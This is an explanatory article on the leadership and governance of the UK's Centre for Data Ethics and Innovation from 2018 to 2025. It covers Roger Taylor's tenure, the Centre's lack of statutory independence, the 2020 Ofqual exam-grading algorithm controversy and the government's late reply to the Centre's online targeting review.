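# Who led the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation: its chairs, board members and executive directors

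## What the Centre was, and what its chair, board and executive director did

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI, or the Centre) was a British government body that advised ministers, regulators and companies on how to govern the use of data and artificial intelligence (AI). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) set it up in 2018, funded it and supplied its staff. In 2023 it moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2024 it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), which the government broke up in January 2025.

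Roger Taylor, Edwina Dunn and Neil Lawrence chaired the Centre's board in turn. Oliver Buckley and then Felicity Burch ran its staff as executive director. Under all five, the Centre was supposed to give ministers independent advice, but ministers appointed its chair and board, held its budget and had to agree its work programme. The government described this arrangement as temporary and promised to secure the Centre's independence in an Act of Parliament, but never did.

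### Why the government created it

The Chancellor committed money to the Centre in the Autumn Budget of 2017. The Conservative manifesto earlier that year had included a commitment on data ethics, and the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Statistical Society and a committee of MPs had already called for some new body on data governance or ethics.

Ministers gave their reasons the following June in DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). Algorithms could infer people's behaviour and emotions, and companies could use them to steer what people bought or which news they read. An automated system might reject a job application with no clear explanation, or reproduce existing inequities in criminal justice. A handful of firms held vast amounts of data. New data protection law dealt with part of this, but the department expected further gaps and wanted a standing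 body to find them. It also thought a reputation for ethical data use would attract investment.

The Centre would not be a regulator. Britain already had regulators for the sectors where AI was being used, and DCMS thought any new powers should probably go to them.

Over 100 organisations and individuals responded, most of them in favour. DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the government's reply that November, records a disagreement about the balance between ethics and innovation. Some businesses thought the plan put too much emphasis on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities and academics tended to worry that a body with close links to industry would struggle to challenge unethical practice. The government replied that the two aims support each other, and it kept both.

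The first terms of reference gave the Centre three functions. It was to analyse and anticipate the risks and opportunities of data and AI, which included looking for gaps in regulation and finding out what the public thought. It was to agree and set out best practice, for instance by working with industry on standards and codes of conduct. It was also to advise on the need for action, through published recommendations to government and expert support for regulators. DCMS asked for independent and impartial advice. It also asked the Centre to consider the economic effects of its advice, including on Britain's appeal to investors in data-driven technology.

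The June draft would have had the Centre set high-level ethical principles for the use of data and AI, and report regularly to Parliament on whether regulation was adequate. DCMS had dropped both roles by November. It said it had strengthened the reporting rules, and in one respect it had, because the government now had to answer substantive recommendations within six months. But instead of reporting to Parliament itself, the Centre would send an annual report to the minister it advised, the Secretary of State in charge of DCMS, who would lay it before Parliament.

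### A committee inside the department

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was legally part of DCMS and, according to its *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019), "not a separate legal entity". Its founding board was an advisory committee of the department, and the department's civil servants staffed the Centre.

A statutory footing would have changed that, because an Act of Parliament would have set out the Centre's existence, independence and powers, and the law would have constrained any minister who wanted to abolish it or rewrite its remit. DCMS called a statutory footing "critical" to the Centre's long-term independence and authority. It suggested that the statutory Centre might be an arm's length body, meaning a public body that operates at some distance from ministers, and might need the power to request information from businesses, regulators and government departments.

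In February 2019 Taylor gave evidence to MPs, published as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). Darren Jones MP asked what the Centre could do if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate with an inquiry. Taylor answered that it had no powers except to say publicly that it had a concern and had met a refusal. Jones then described academics who had reviewed a police force's predictive software for an ethics assessment. The suppliers cited commercial sensitivity, and the academics received documents with essentially everything blacked out. Taylor agreed that in such cases the Centre would have to work with regulators that had legal powers to demand information, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

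Taylor thought the natural first step would be to seek a power to request information, possibly followed by a duty on regulators to respond to the Centre's recommendations, but he wanted to test the model before asking for either. Legislation would also have been the time to settle whether the Centre should answer to the Secretary of State or to Parliament, and whether its funding should still come through DCMS. He hoped the government would take this up early in 2020. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2019) put the subject on the agenda for its July 2019 board meeting.

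### The three offices

The chair, a part-time public appointee chosen by DCMS, led the board and spoke for the Centre. DCMS announced the appointment of Taylor, co-founder of the healthcare data company Dr Foster, in its press release *Huge boost to UK's data capability* on 13 June 2018. Taylor told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the job took two or three days a week, on top of one or two days chairing Ofqual, the exams regulator for England.

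The chair could set the Centre's direction but could not decide its work programme alone. Each year the chair wrote to the Secretary of State with a list of proposed work that the board had approved. After discussion, the Secretary of State and the board both had to agree the final version. The Secretary of State could ask for extra work at any point, and the Centre would then consider whether it had anything useful to offer. The chair was accountable to the Secretary of State for the Centre's overall performance.

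The founding board had eleven members besides Taylor. Jeremy Wright, by then Secretary of State, appointed them for two years from 26 November 2018 after an open competition, according to DCMS's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*. All eleven were still on the attendance list in May 2021, so the department must have extended their terms.

The founding board planned eight meetings for 2019. Some members also sat on project steering groups, which were to meet about every six weeks. The Centre's *Remuneration information of the CDEI advisory board* lists the later advisory board's commitment as up to three days a month, for £10,800 a year.

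On paper, the founding board had real authority over the Centre's output and was accountable for its work and recommendations. According to the Centre's published minutes, the board set a quorum of two thirds at its first meeting, agreed to make decisions by simple majority, and expected members to support those decisions. In March 2019 it approved the split of the coming year's budget, a procedure for signing off spending, and the Centre's strategy. It also approved the work programme, which still had to go to the Secretary of State, according to that meeting's minutes.

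Ministers also had final approval of the Framework Agreement, which set out relations between the Centre and DCMS. Board members commented on a draft in January 2019 and were broadly content with it. However, it gave the government six months to answer a recommendation, which seemed a long time to members, since select committees of MPs get a reply in three. They asked staff to find out whether DCMS would accept three months, according to the Centre's minutes.

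The executive director was the full-time official who ran the staff and the work programme, recruiting people, managing projects and bringing proposals to the board. The director had no vote on those proposals, and the early minutes list Buckley among the observers. The consultation paper had promised that staff would report directly to the board, but they were DCMS civil servants, so the executive director answered to the board for the work and to DCMS as an employer. DCMS also controlled the post. When it advertised the job in early 2021, it raised the grade to the second level of the Senior Civil Service and offered an 18-month contract, with an optional extension, at £93,000 to £115,000 (Civil Service World, *DCMS upgrades Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation role*, 2021).

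This arrangement lasted until September 2021, when ministers replaced the founding board with an advisory board whose task was to support the staff. In the new rules the Centre published, "Chair" means the chair of the advisory board, and the Secretary of State appoints any deputy or interim chair as well.

### Money and staff

The Centre had a small budget. At the 2019 hearing, Bill Grant MP put its initial funding at £9 million over three years to 2020/21, and Taylor did not dispute the figure. By comparison, the AI Sector Deal, the government's 2018 package for the AI industry, was worth up to £950 million in public, business and academic money.

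| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £2.5 million (2019/20) | £4.5 million (2021/22) |
| Staff | 3 (2018) | 46 (2021) |

These figures come from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Two year review* (2021), which also counts twelve published reports. Taylor told MPs that even the existing remit needed more money than the government had budgeted. He ruled out any serious attempt to raise public awareness of AI on that budget and warned regulators not to expect a "hit team" whenever they had a problem with an algorithm. The board found little spare money in the 2019/20 budget and concluded that any large extra commission would mean asking for more or postponing other work. Recruitment may have been a tighter constraint than money. The Centre expected to underspend by about £100,000 in 2018/19, and it was suggested at the March 2019 meeting that finding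 people with the right technical skills was the bigger risk.

### Who held the posts, and when

| Name | Office | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Taylor | Chair | July 2018 | July 2021 |
| Edwina Dunn | Interim chair | September 2021 | Probably January 2023 |
| Neil Lawrence | Interim chair | Probably early 2023 | September 2023, when the board closed |
| Oliver Buckley | Executive director | Head of the team by January 2019; executive director by July 2019 | Between 20 May and August 2021 |
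| Felicity Burch | Executive director | August 2021 | Still in charge after the change of name in February 2024 |

Taylor's dates are the most certain. The Centre gave his term as July 2018 to July 2021, and Taylor (2021) wrote in *Reflections from Roger Taylor* on 30 June that he was finishing that week. Dunn, the deputy chair, became interim chair on 10 September 2021 with DCMS's ministerial statement *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*.

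The handover to Lawrence is harder to date. In *Edwina Dunn reflections from the CDEI advisory board*, Dunn (2023) said goodbye on 24 January 2023 and did not mention a successor as chair. A membership list from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation shows Lawrence as interim chair but gives no start date. The list is marked as updated in April 2022, which would put the handover nine months earlier. Early 2023 fits Dunn's farewell better, but neither document confirms the date.

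Buckley came from the department, where he had been deputy director for the Digital Charter and data ethics. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Oliver Buckley*, a profile from a Cambridge University policy network, describes him as the Centre's founding executive director but gives no dates. He attended the first board meeting in December 2018 as a member of staff, and reported to the board in January and March 2019 as "Head of CDEI Team". The earliest dated use of the title "executive director" is from 2 July 2019, when he spoke at a City of London event covered in Global Government Forum's *UK data ethics chief warns of threat to public trust* (2019). This may have been a new appointment or just a new title for the same job.

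His departure has no exact date either. The agenda that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021) issued for 20 May 2021 still lists him as executive director, nearly three months after applications for the post had closed. City A.M.'s *Government's data ethics centre poaches CBI digital director as new lead* reported that Burch, then director of innovation and digital at the Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby group, was due to start in August, but gave no day. No acting director has been identified for the weeks in between. The board papers don't cover this period, as the publication log for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *board meeting agendas and minutes* (2019) lists no meeting between May and October 2021.

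Burch was executive director at the time of that October meeting. She still held the post on 18 October 2023, when she answered questions for Daniels (2023), in *Institutions of Innovation*. An undated conference biography, The AI Summit London's *Felicity Burch*, describes her as leading the unit under its later name.

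## Roger Taylor: his views on governing AI, and the 2020 exam grades

Roger Taylor studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and reported on technology for the Financial Times before going into the data business, according to *The Interview*, Staufenberg's profile of him in the education newspaper Schools Week. In 2000 he co-founded Dr Foster, which turned public data into independent ratings of healthcare. He also advised the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, and wrote two books, *God Bless the NHS* (2014) and *Transparency and the Open Society* (2016), according to his King's College London staff profile, *Roger Taylor*. The second book argued for transparency within limits. When DCMS chose him to lead the Centre, he had chaired Ofqual since December 2016.

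### Why Taylor compared AI to a drug

In his farewell essay of 30 June 2021, Taylor compared AI to a drug rather than a bicycle. People who buy a bicycle can find out for themselves whether it works, but a patient who feels better after taking a pill can't tell whether the pill was the cause, so judging a medicine takes a lot of hard data. Taylor thought the same was true of AI. For example, a company that buys software to screen job applicants never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

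Taylor argued that agreed standards of evidence would let buyers tell valuable products from "snake oil", and that uncertainty about what good governance looks like was a major barrier to adoption. This was his answer to the businesses that had feared, in the 2018 consultation, that the Centre would put ethics before innovation.

Taylor wanted the regulator for each sector to lead on AI, because AI in a driverless car raises different problems from AI in a diagnostic tool or a social media feed. A central expert body would support and coordinate these regulators, and the Centre was meant to be that body. His comparison of AI to drugs could equally support a single AI regulator, since Britain has a single medicines regulator, which licenses drugs before they go on sale.

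By 2021, Taylor acknowledged, the European Union was leading a move towards overarching AI laws and new AI regulators, and Britain had in a sense "lost ground" since 2019, when it set out to lead the debate. He put this down to the pandemic, Brexit and a change of government. He still thought the British model was right, but said the country had to do much more to show that it worked.

Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, argued at a parliamentary meeting in June 2023 that an overarching law was needed because sector regulators leave gaps. Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) records the meeting. For example, no sector regulator exists to check an AI system that sorts candidates for job interviews. Equality and data protection law do apply, but Bennett said both were weakly enforced. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute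 added that regulators can use existing statutes to enforce fairness and safety, but have no comparable basis for enforcing transparency or redress. Taylor's essay proposed nothing to fill the gaps between sector regulators except the central body, which had no powers.

The essay also dealt with public trust. The Centre's surveys during the pandemic had found that most people wanted the government to use data-driven technology to address their concerns, but only 8% thought they benefited directly from its use of data about them. Taylor blamed the government's habit of starting with the most contentious uses, such as predictive policing and child protection. He wrote that high-stakes decisions were unlikely to win people over, and that the government would do better to help them find training, manage a pension or look for a job. He did not mention exam grades, although he had chaired the exam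 regulator the year before, when its high-stakes grading algorithm was withdrawn four days after results came out.

### How Ofqual calculated the grades

In February 2019, MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked Taylor whether he could manage chairing both Ofqual and the Centre. He treated this as a question about his time, and said he had spoken to Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, before applying to the Centre and that she was comfortable with the arrangement. At the same hearing he said that the people most affected by automated systems often get the least chance to express a view before an organisation deploys those systems.

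Thirteen months later the pandemic closed schools. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled the summer exams on 18 March 2020 and directed Ofqual to produce grades from teachers' assessments while avoiding excessive grade inflation. Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's model used the school's past results and the students' earlier attainment to work out how many of each grade the school should get, then used the ranking to decide who got them. Very small classes had too little data for this, so teachers' grades carried more weight in those classes.

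Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had submitted. On 17 August Ofqual abandoned the model and let students have their teachers' grades.

Taylor explained the underlying problem to MPs on 2 September, in evidence published as the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). He gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. All of them can reasonably think of themselves as A students, but in a normal year about 200 have a bad day in the exam and get a B. In 2020 there was no exam, and the model was required to keep results in line with earlier years, so it had to withhold an A from 200 students who had never had the bad day.

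The model could even produce more wrong grades than giving everyone an A. If nothing distinguished the 1,000 students from each other, 160 of the 200 who missed out would have got an A in the exam, and 160 of the 800 who received one would not have, making 320 wrong grades. Giving everyone an A would make 200 wrong grades, all of them too generous. Teachers' rankings did carry some information, but the model would do better than that only if more than half of the 200 students ranked at the bottom would really have missed an A. The model protected the total number of As, which mattered to universities with a fixed number of places and to the following year's applicants, who would compete with these students.

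### The charge of bias

Critics quickly noticed that the Centre's chair also chaired Ofqual. In July 2019 the Centre had published an interim report on bias, which warned that algorithms can go wrong through "biases in underlying datasets" and named socio-economic background as a possible basis for unfairness. Byline Times' *Exams Watchdog Boss Flouted Concerns on Algorithm Bias* accused Taylor of going against his own organisation's advice, since the model relied on schools' past results and private schools had historically done better. Steerpike made the same complaint in the Spectator, in *Ofqual boss's algorithm malfunction*. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, listed Taylor's dual role among the "obvious obstacles or conflicts" that closer working between departments would have revealed. The Centre would otherwise have been a natural place to seek an outside opinion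 on Ofqual's model.

Ofqual had checked for bias, but MPs and officials disagreed about what the checks showed. Robert Halfon, who chaired the Education Committee, quoted Department for Education figures for grades C and above, in which the teachers' grades and the model's differed by 10.42% for pupils from lower socio-economic groups and 8.34% for pupils from higher ones. Taylor replied that moderation had given strong candidates from disadvantaged communities a better relative outcome than teachers' grades alone. Michelle Meadows, an Ofqual executive director, said the final grade was what counted, and that final results for different groups had shifted only about as much as in previous years.

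Both sets of figures can be right. Halfon's figures show how far each group's grades fell from its teachers' assessments, while Ofqual's compare final results with earlier years. If teachers had been more generous to poorer pupils, a model that restored the usual pattern would cut those pupils' grades more than others' but leave the gap between the groups at its usual size.

The exception for small classes is harder to defend. In his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor conceded that it had favoured private schools in particular and put larger schools and colleges at a disadvantage. Ofqual knew this beforehand but could not find a solution. Taylor argued that private schools would have gained even more without any moderation. Ofqual also knew that the model would produce some plainly anomalous grades, including for bright students at schools with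 poor past results. It estimated that these made up about 0.2% of grades and left them to the appeals process, because its lawyers had advised that correcting them beforehand would mean making arbitrary judgments.

Christian Wakeford MP did not believe the problem was that small, and told Taylor about a college where the model had downgraded over 70% of students. Taylor answered that 98% of grades matched the teacher's or differed by one grade, but he accepted that a student could miss out on a university place because of a single grade.

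### Accuracy and legitimacy

Taylor apologised several times, but he never accepted that Ofqual had built a bad model. His written statement to MPs said a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. He developed this argument in *Is the algorithm working for us?* (Taylor, 2021), a think-tank paper published two weeks before his farewell essay. He wrote that the algorithm had done what Ofqual asked of it, but that the task itself was unfair. He called the decision to use an algorithm a "colossal error of judgment", according to The National's *Ofqual was forced to abandon plans for leaving certificate*.

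The paper distinguishes accuracy from legitimacy. A grading process is accurate if it measures how good students are at a subject, and legitimate if people accept its decisions, including the mistaken ones. Exams are not especially accurate. In *Legitimacy and Ofqual*, a critique for the higher education site Wonkhe, Kernohan noted that Ofqual's analysis suggested calculated grades might come closer to a student's "true grade". But a student who does badly in an exam has at least sat it. Taylor thought people could rationally prefer a process they accept to a more accurate one they don't.

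There is good evidence for part of this. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each used a different model, and each had to abandon it. Taylor told MPs that Scotland had given more weight to teachers' grades, as some of Ofqual's critics wanted, and that this had not made the results any more acceptable. But his own example of the 1,000 students suggests that accuracy was a problem too, because many students who thought the model had got their grade wrong were probably right.

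Taylor's alternatives had problems too. One was to issue leaving certificates, cancel every university offer and have universities make new ones using teachers' grades. Kernohan pointed out that this would have left large numbers of students unsure of their places, on top of the anger over grades. Taylor also argued that universities should have made more places available, which is roughly what happened after the grading model was dropped. The following summer, schools warned that students with top grades had no offers because universities had taken too many students the year before.

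Dennis Sherwood, a critic of Ofqual's grading, questioned how far ministers had imposed the task on Ofqual. Taylor wrote in his paper that Ofqual had proposed either socially distanced exams or leaving certificates, and that the government had turned down both. In *An A\*, in Reputation Management?*, Sherwood went back to Ofqual's advice of 16 March 2020. Ofqual had considered eleven options and shortlisted three, including statistically moderated teachers' grades. Leaving certificates were among the eight it had dropped. Taylor had been more accurate when he told MPs that calculated grades were Ofqual's third choice. In the same advice, Ofqual had warned ministers that moderating grades fairly for all students would be "challenging, if not impossible".

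### Why Ofqual kept the model secret

If the real difficulty was that students would never accept such grades, Ofqual could have found that out earlier by showing people its plans. On 11 July 2020 the Education Committee called on Ofqual to publish the model immediately. Ofqual had already released some information about the model, but it held back the algebra and the definition of a small class until results day.

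Taylor gave two reasons why Ofqual did not publish the formula in full. Schools that knew the formula might have adjusted their grades to suit it, and after schools had submitted their grades, full publication would have let some students work out their results early. The first reason no longer applied after June, when schools submitted their grades. The second explains why Ofqual did not publish everything, but not why it had so much trouble sharing the details with independent statisticians.

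The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two experts, and Ofqual asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. According to Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*, Taylor called Ofqual's approach "normal and entirely ethical" and said the agreement left the experts free to comment on the model. The society's president and vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), replied that the experts could have discussed only what Ofqual chose to publish. For five years, the experts could not have revealed anything else they learned about how Ofqual chose the model, including who had set the limit on grade inflation. The society had raised its concerns on 13 May and waited 51 days for a reply, which did not address the agreement's terms.

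Outsiders could estimate the model's effect without the formula. Huy Duong, who had been writing to Ofqual with warnings since April, used a slide about the model that Ofqual showed at an event on 21 July to estimate that nearly 40% of A-level grades would fall. The Guardian printed his estimate six days before results day, and it was correct. Taylor has pointed to the broad support for moderation in the spring, when 89% of those who answered Ofqual's consultation backed its aims. Sherwood replies that he too had been part of that consensus, because he had assumed Ofqual would use statistics to spot schools with odd-looking grades and then talk to them.

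The Office for Statistics Regulation's March 2021 review of all four UK models, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, supports Taylor on several points. It found that staff had acted with integrity, that attainment gaps had not widened and that any model would have struggled to win public confidence. It also found that the exam regulators had not fully communicated the limits of their models, had not published full details of their methods in advance and had sought too little outside statistical challenge. They had tested public acceptance of the process more than how people would react to its effect on individuals. The review concluded that different choices in some areas might have led to a different outcome, a possibility that Taylor's account leaves little room for.

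Secrecy is therefore a bigger problem for Taylor's argument than he acknowledged. Staufenberg told him that showing the model to a group of statisticians is not the same as showing it to everyone, and found him unconcerned because he thought no algorithm would have worked. But if legitimacy depends on what people will accept, Ofqual needed to know what people thought before it issued the grades.

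### A regulator with a statute

Unlike the Centre, Ofqual had a statutory footing. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that the law required Ofqual to award valid grades, maintain standards from year to year and command public confidence, and that it could refuse a minister's direction that directly contradicted those duties. A paper for ministers on 1 May 2020 had warned of widespread dissatisfaction and a risk to public confidence. In his written statement, Taylor accepted that Ofqual could have rejected the policy. Ofqual went ahead because it thought this was in students' best interests, and because Taylor believed that elected politicians should make the basic choice.

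The weekend after results day tested Ofqual's independence more directly. Williamson had announced that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual doubted mock results were reliable enough, but it wrote rules for such appeals, agreed them with the department and published them at about 3pm on Saturday 15 August. That evening Williamson phoned Collier to object. She told him the board had made the decision and she could not reverse it, so he phoned Taylor. Taylor also defended the rules, but he called the board together at around 10pm, and Ofqual took the rules off its website that night. By Sunday evening Ofqual had decided to abandon the model.

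Halfon suggested that an independent regulator could have said no. Taylor said public confidence would have suffered if Ofqual and the Secretary of State had announced different policies, and insisted that Ofqual had acted "with full independence". According to Staufenberg, board minutes show that he and Collier had advised against changing position. Taylor had argued in 2019 that the Centre's independence would depend on how its board behaved, with or without a statute. Ofqual's experience gives that view some support, since its board had legal protection and still gave way within hours of a minister's call.

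### After Ofqual

Taylor left Ofqual in December 2020 but stayed on at the Centre. He told Staufenberg that 2021 would be another difficult year for exams, and that keeping "the same grey, old bloke in place" would not help Ofqual. In a review published while Taylor still chaired the Centre, the statistics regulator recommended that the Centre help write guidance for public bodies that want to test whether people will accept their models.

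Taylor later advised the consultancy Accenture on responsible AI, and in that role gave evidence at the June 2023 meeting where Bennett and Leslie spoke. The meeting was about the government's new white paper on AI regulation, which set out five principles for existing regulators to apply, with central support from government. This was close to the model Taylor had defended in 2021, and he still agreed with its aims. But according to the Big Innovation Centre, he told the meeting that the plan was not credible.

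Taylor's main objection was that rules work only when people can tell whether they are following them. A company can test its system against a technical standard and still not know whether the result is good enough to be lawful, and he saw nothing in the white paper that would resolve this. He thought it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect generalist civil servants to coordinate so many regulators. If the government gave regulators new duties without the money to carry them out, they would issue vague guidance, and responsible companies would hold back, leaving the market to less responsible ones. That would make the plan "worse than useless". He suggested that ministers press companies to propose a way to regulate themselves, at least as a starting point, though he admitted he did not know the answer.

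Taylor is now an honorary professor at King's College London, where he works on the practical impact of its Centre for Data Futures. According to King's College London's *Centre for Data Futures*, the centre studies how people can take part in decisions about data-driven tools, from data collection onwards. His listed interests include new forms of control over data that would let people contest what algorithms do to them.

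## The founding board and Oliver Buckley: independence without a statute

Taylor believed the Centre's independence would depend on how its board behaved, so the choice of members mattered. The government did not explain each of its eleven choices, but the posts DCMS listed in November 2018 make most of the reasons fairly clear.

| Chosen for | Member | Post when appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Data industry | Edwina Dunn | Chief executive of Starcount; founder of Dunnhumby |
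| Philosophy | Luciano Floridi | Professor of philosophy and ethics of information, Oxford |
| Ethics advice | Susan Liautaud | Founder of the Ethics Incubator; also at Stanford |
| AI research | Adrian Weller | Programme director for AI, Alan Turing Institute |
| AI in business | Kriti Sharma | Vice-president for AI at Sage, a software company |
| AI in business | Richard Sargeant | Chief commercial officer, ASI Data Science |
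| Regulation | Patricia Hodgson | Former chair of Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Regulation | Glenys Stacey | Chief Inspector of Probation; former head of Ofqual |
| Public trust | Steven Croft | Bishop of Oxford |
| Public trust | Robert Winston | Professor of science and society, Imperial College London |
| Parliament | Kate Rock | Member of the House of Lords committee on AI |

The "public trust" label comes from Taylor, who told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that he did not quite know what to call Croft and Winston, except people "whom the public would rightly trust". Winston was well known for his work on the ethics of IVF, and Croft sat on the same Lords committee as Rock. Nobody on the list had a post at a consumer or civil liberties group, which probably did not reassure the charities that had worried about the Centre's links to industry.

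Dunn knew targeting from the seller's side through Dunnhumby, which had made its name by analysing data from Tesco's Clubcard so that the supermarket could tailor offers to its shoppers. At the Centre she joined the steering group for the review of online targeting. By November 2020 she was deputy chair, and she led the board's dealings with the consultants reviewing the Centre's future.

Floridi ran the Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford and chaired the Alan Turing Institute's data ethics group. DCMS had dropped its plan for the Centre to set ethical principles for everyone else, but the board still wanted some to guide its own work, and in January 2019 it decided to adapt existing ones. By July the members working on this had found that the hard part was applying widely accepted principles to particular cases. The July minutes single out Floridi's contribution as particularly important, but they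 seldom attribute opinions to individual members and contain nothing from him on the Centre's status.

Buckley had worked on the Digital Charter, the government programme that produced the Centre. At the City of London event in July 2019, he warned of a threat to public trust, a concern the board had shared from the start. According to the Centre, members at the board's first meeting wanted to learn from the public's reaction to GM foods, nuclear waste and the MMR vaccine. Buckley's position was awkward because he was a DCMS civil servant whose job included preparing the Centre to leave DCMS.

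### The case for managing without a statute

At the February 2019 hearing, Vicky Ford MP asked Taylor what difference a statutory footing would make. He said he did not think it would make "the blindest bit of difference".

Taylor argued that because the Centre could only advise, it needed to be free to choose its subjects and say what it thought. He believed it already was. The board had to agree each year's work programme, so a minister could not simply impose one, and the Secretary of State had to respond to the Centre's recommendations. If nothing came of them, Taylor said, he would not hesitate to call out the failure. In his view, the members understood their duty and would act independently whether or not an Act of Parliament told them to.

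He agreed with Ford that a law was the right way to secure an independent advisory body, and that other countries might follow Britain's example. But he thought the Centre could manage without a law while it worked out which powers to ask for.

The MPs were less comfortable with Taylor's argument that a statute would make little difference to a body that could only advise. Darren Jones had already tried to give the Centre a statutory footing through the Data Protection Bill and, in his words, had "failed miserably". His question about the Department for Work and Pensions had shown that the Centre could not demand information. This exposed a gap in Taylor's argument, because a statute could have given the Centre powers beyond advising.

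Jones then asked what would happen when ministers changed. Chief scientific advisers had told the committee that some Secretaries of State liked to listen to evidence and others did not. Taylor could cite only the requirement to respond, and conceded that this was "the limitation of it". The government had committed to that requirement but had not put it in law.

The MPs also worried about money. Jones had noticed that the 2018 Budget funded specific projects, and asked whether the Centre would be able to pursue work that brought it into conflict with government policy. Taylor replied that the £2.5 million did not depend on particular projects, although the Centre had agreed its first ones with the Treasury and DCMS. He said he would be nervous if future funding were tied too closely to specific work. When Bill Grant suggested that the Centre was "at the mercy of DCMS", Taylor answered that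 its budget currently came through DCMS.

Nobody asked about appointments, although DCMS had chosen every member. This was probably the weakest point in Taylor's case, because if a body's independence depends on the character of its members, whoever picks them has a great deal of control over it.

### What the board wanted

The board was more interested in statutory status than its chair had seemed. In December 2018 it wanted the Centre's strategy to cover how the Centre could become an independent statutory body, and in January 2019 it asked for stronger language about independence from government.

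In April 2019 members discussed whether the Online Harms Bill, the government's planned law on internet safety, could be used to put the Centre on a statutory footing. But according to the Centre's minutes for that month, officials would presume that a statutory Centre should move out of London, and the board objected. In June staff were drafting a short paper on smart speakers, and some of the information they needed was available only from the companies that made and sold the devices. The board thought the paper might serve as an example of why the Centre needed statutory powers.

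The fullest discussion came on 18 July 2019, five months after Taylor's evidence to MPs. The board decided that it wanted to be part of legislation soon rather than wait for a later opportunity, because the problems were urgent. Erika Lewis, a DCMS official, replied that the department would need a detailed proposal covering the Centre's remit and powers. Members also agreed that the Centre should demonstrate its impact in the meantime to strengthen its case for independence from the department.

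Six days later Boris Johnson became prime minister, and Jeremy Wright, whose department had promised the statute, left DCMS. At its September meeting in Edinburgh, the board discussed the functions, powers and type of arm's length body that legislation could create, and how to fund it outside central government. The statute was still under discussion in January 2020.

In May 2020, as it prepared a bid for money in the government's Spending Review, the board discussed how to balance independence with closeness to government and how to show that the Centre could help with economic recovery and leaving the EU. The board had wanted legislation soon in July 2019, but on 24 September 2020 it agreed that the Centre should "continue to pursue independence of Government in the medium term", according to the minutes.

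That same month the government published its National Data Strategy, which proposed a new role for the Centre. In November, board members told DCMS officials that the strategy generally left out the concept of ethics. DCMS and the Centre were about to bring in consultants to clarify the Centre's purpose.

The consultants presented their first findings on 27 January 2021. They suggested that the Centre would have more impact if it focused on particular topics, and noted that the strategy would move it towards putting policy into practice. Some members argued for making the Centre a statutory body, perhaps answerable to Parliament, to give it permanence and authority. But the consultants' recommendations would go to DCMS, which would decide the Centre's long-term future. Members spent much of the rest of the meeting asking how they could contribute, and discussed also sending DCMS their collective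 views.

It had also become clearer who controlled appointments. In September 2020 the board heard that the Centre would launch a process to update the board's membership. In January 2021 Buckley told members that DCMS owned the process and was designing it "with input from CDEI". He also reminded them that their terms would end in May and that ministers would settle budgets in the spring, according to the Centre's minutes. Ministers decided against a statute in September 2021.

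The minutes give Taylor some support, as they contain no example of a minister blocking a report or changing a recommendation. The board could also be firm with its partners. In November 2020 it sent back a report on Bristol City Council's use of data and asked for stronger recommendations before the council saw it. Members said the Centre should be prepared to advise an organisation to halt a project. Taylor was largely right that the Centre could speak freely without a statute, but it could not protect its own future because DCMS controlled its budget, its membership and the review of its role.

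### Online targeting and the late reply

In early February 2020, the Centre published its review of online targeting, the use of data about people to decide which posts, videos and adverts they see. The government had commissioned the review in the 2018 Budget, but the board had insisted on keeping political campaigning in scope. As an example, one member said in April 2019 that rival campaigns can't easily challenge each other's targeted messages because neither may know what the other is telling voters.

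Staff examined the work of eight regulators, and Ipsos MORI ran discussions with the public around the country. Early results suggested that most groups understood little about targeting, including people comfortable with technology. Participants liked personalised services but worried about vulnerable users. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the Centre's proposals included regulation of the systems that promote and recommend content, and powers to make platforms give independent researchers access.

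The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Response to Interim Report* (2020), a letter to the Competition and Markets Authority, pointed out that these were the Centre's first formal recommendations to government. They were therefore the first real test of Taylor's claim that ministers had to respond. The Centre's strategy described the government as "bound to consider and respond publicly". The six-month deadline, which the board had thought too long, expired in early August 2020.

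The government's reply to the targeting review is dated 1 July 2021, nearly eleven months late and in the week Taylor was leaving the Centre. In the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), Oliver Dowden, by then Secretary of State, thanked him and said the review had significantly informed online safety policy. He listed what the government had published since the review, including its full response on online harms in December 2020 and a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021. The letter did not go through the recommendations one by one, and left the detail to a separate annex, the UK government's *Appendix B* (2021).

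The delay probably mattered less to policy than to Taylor's argument. Ministers were already working on a law in the same area, and the Centre's staff had been sharing evidence with them. A statutory deadline might have slipped as well. But Taylor had told MPs that he would call out failures, and the minutes of the three board meetings between September 2020 and January 2021 contain no complaint about the missing reply. Dowden attended the last of these meetings, where, according to the minutes, the board explained the Centre's usefulness and encouraged him to keep funding it.

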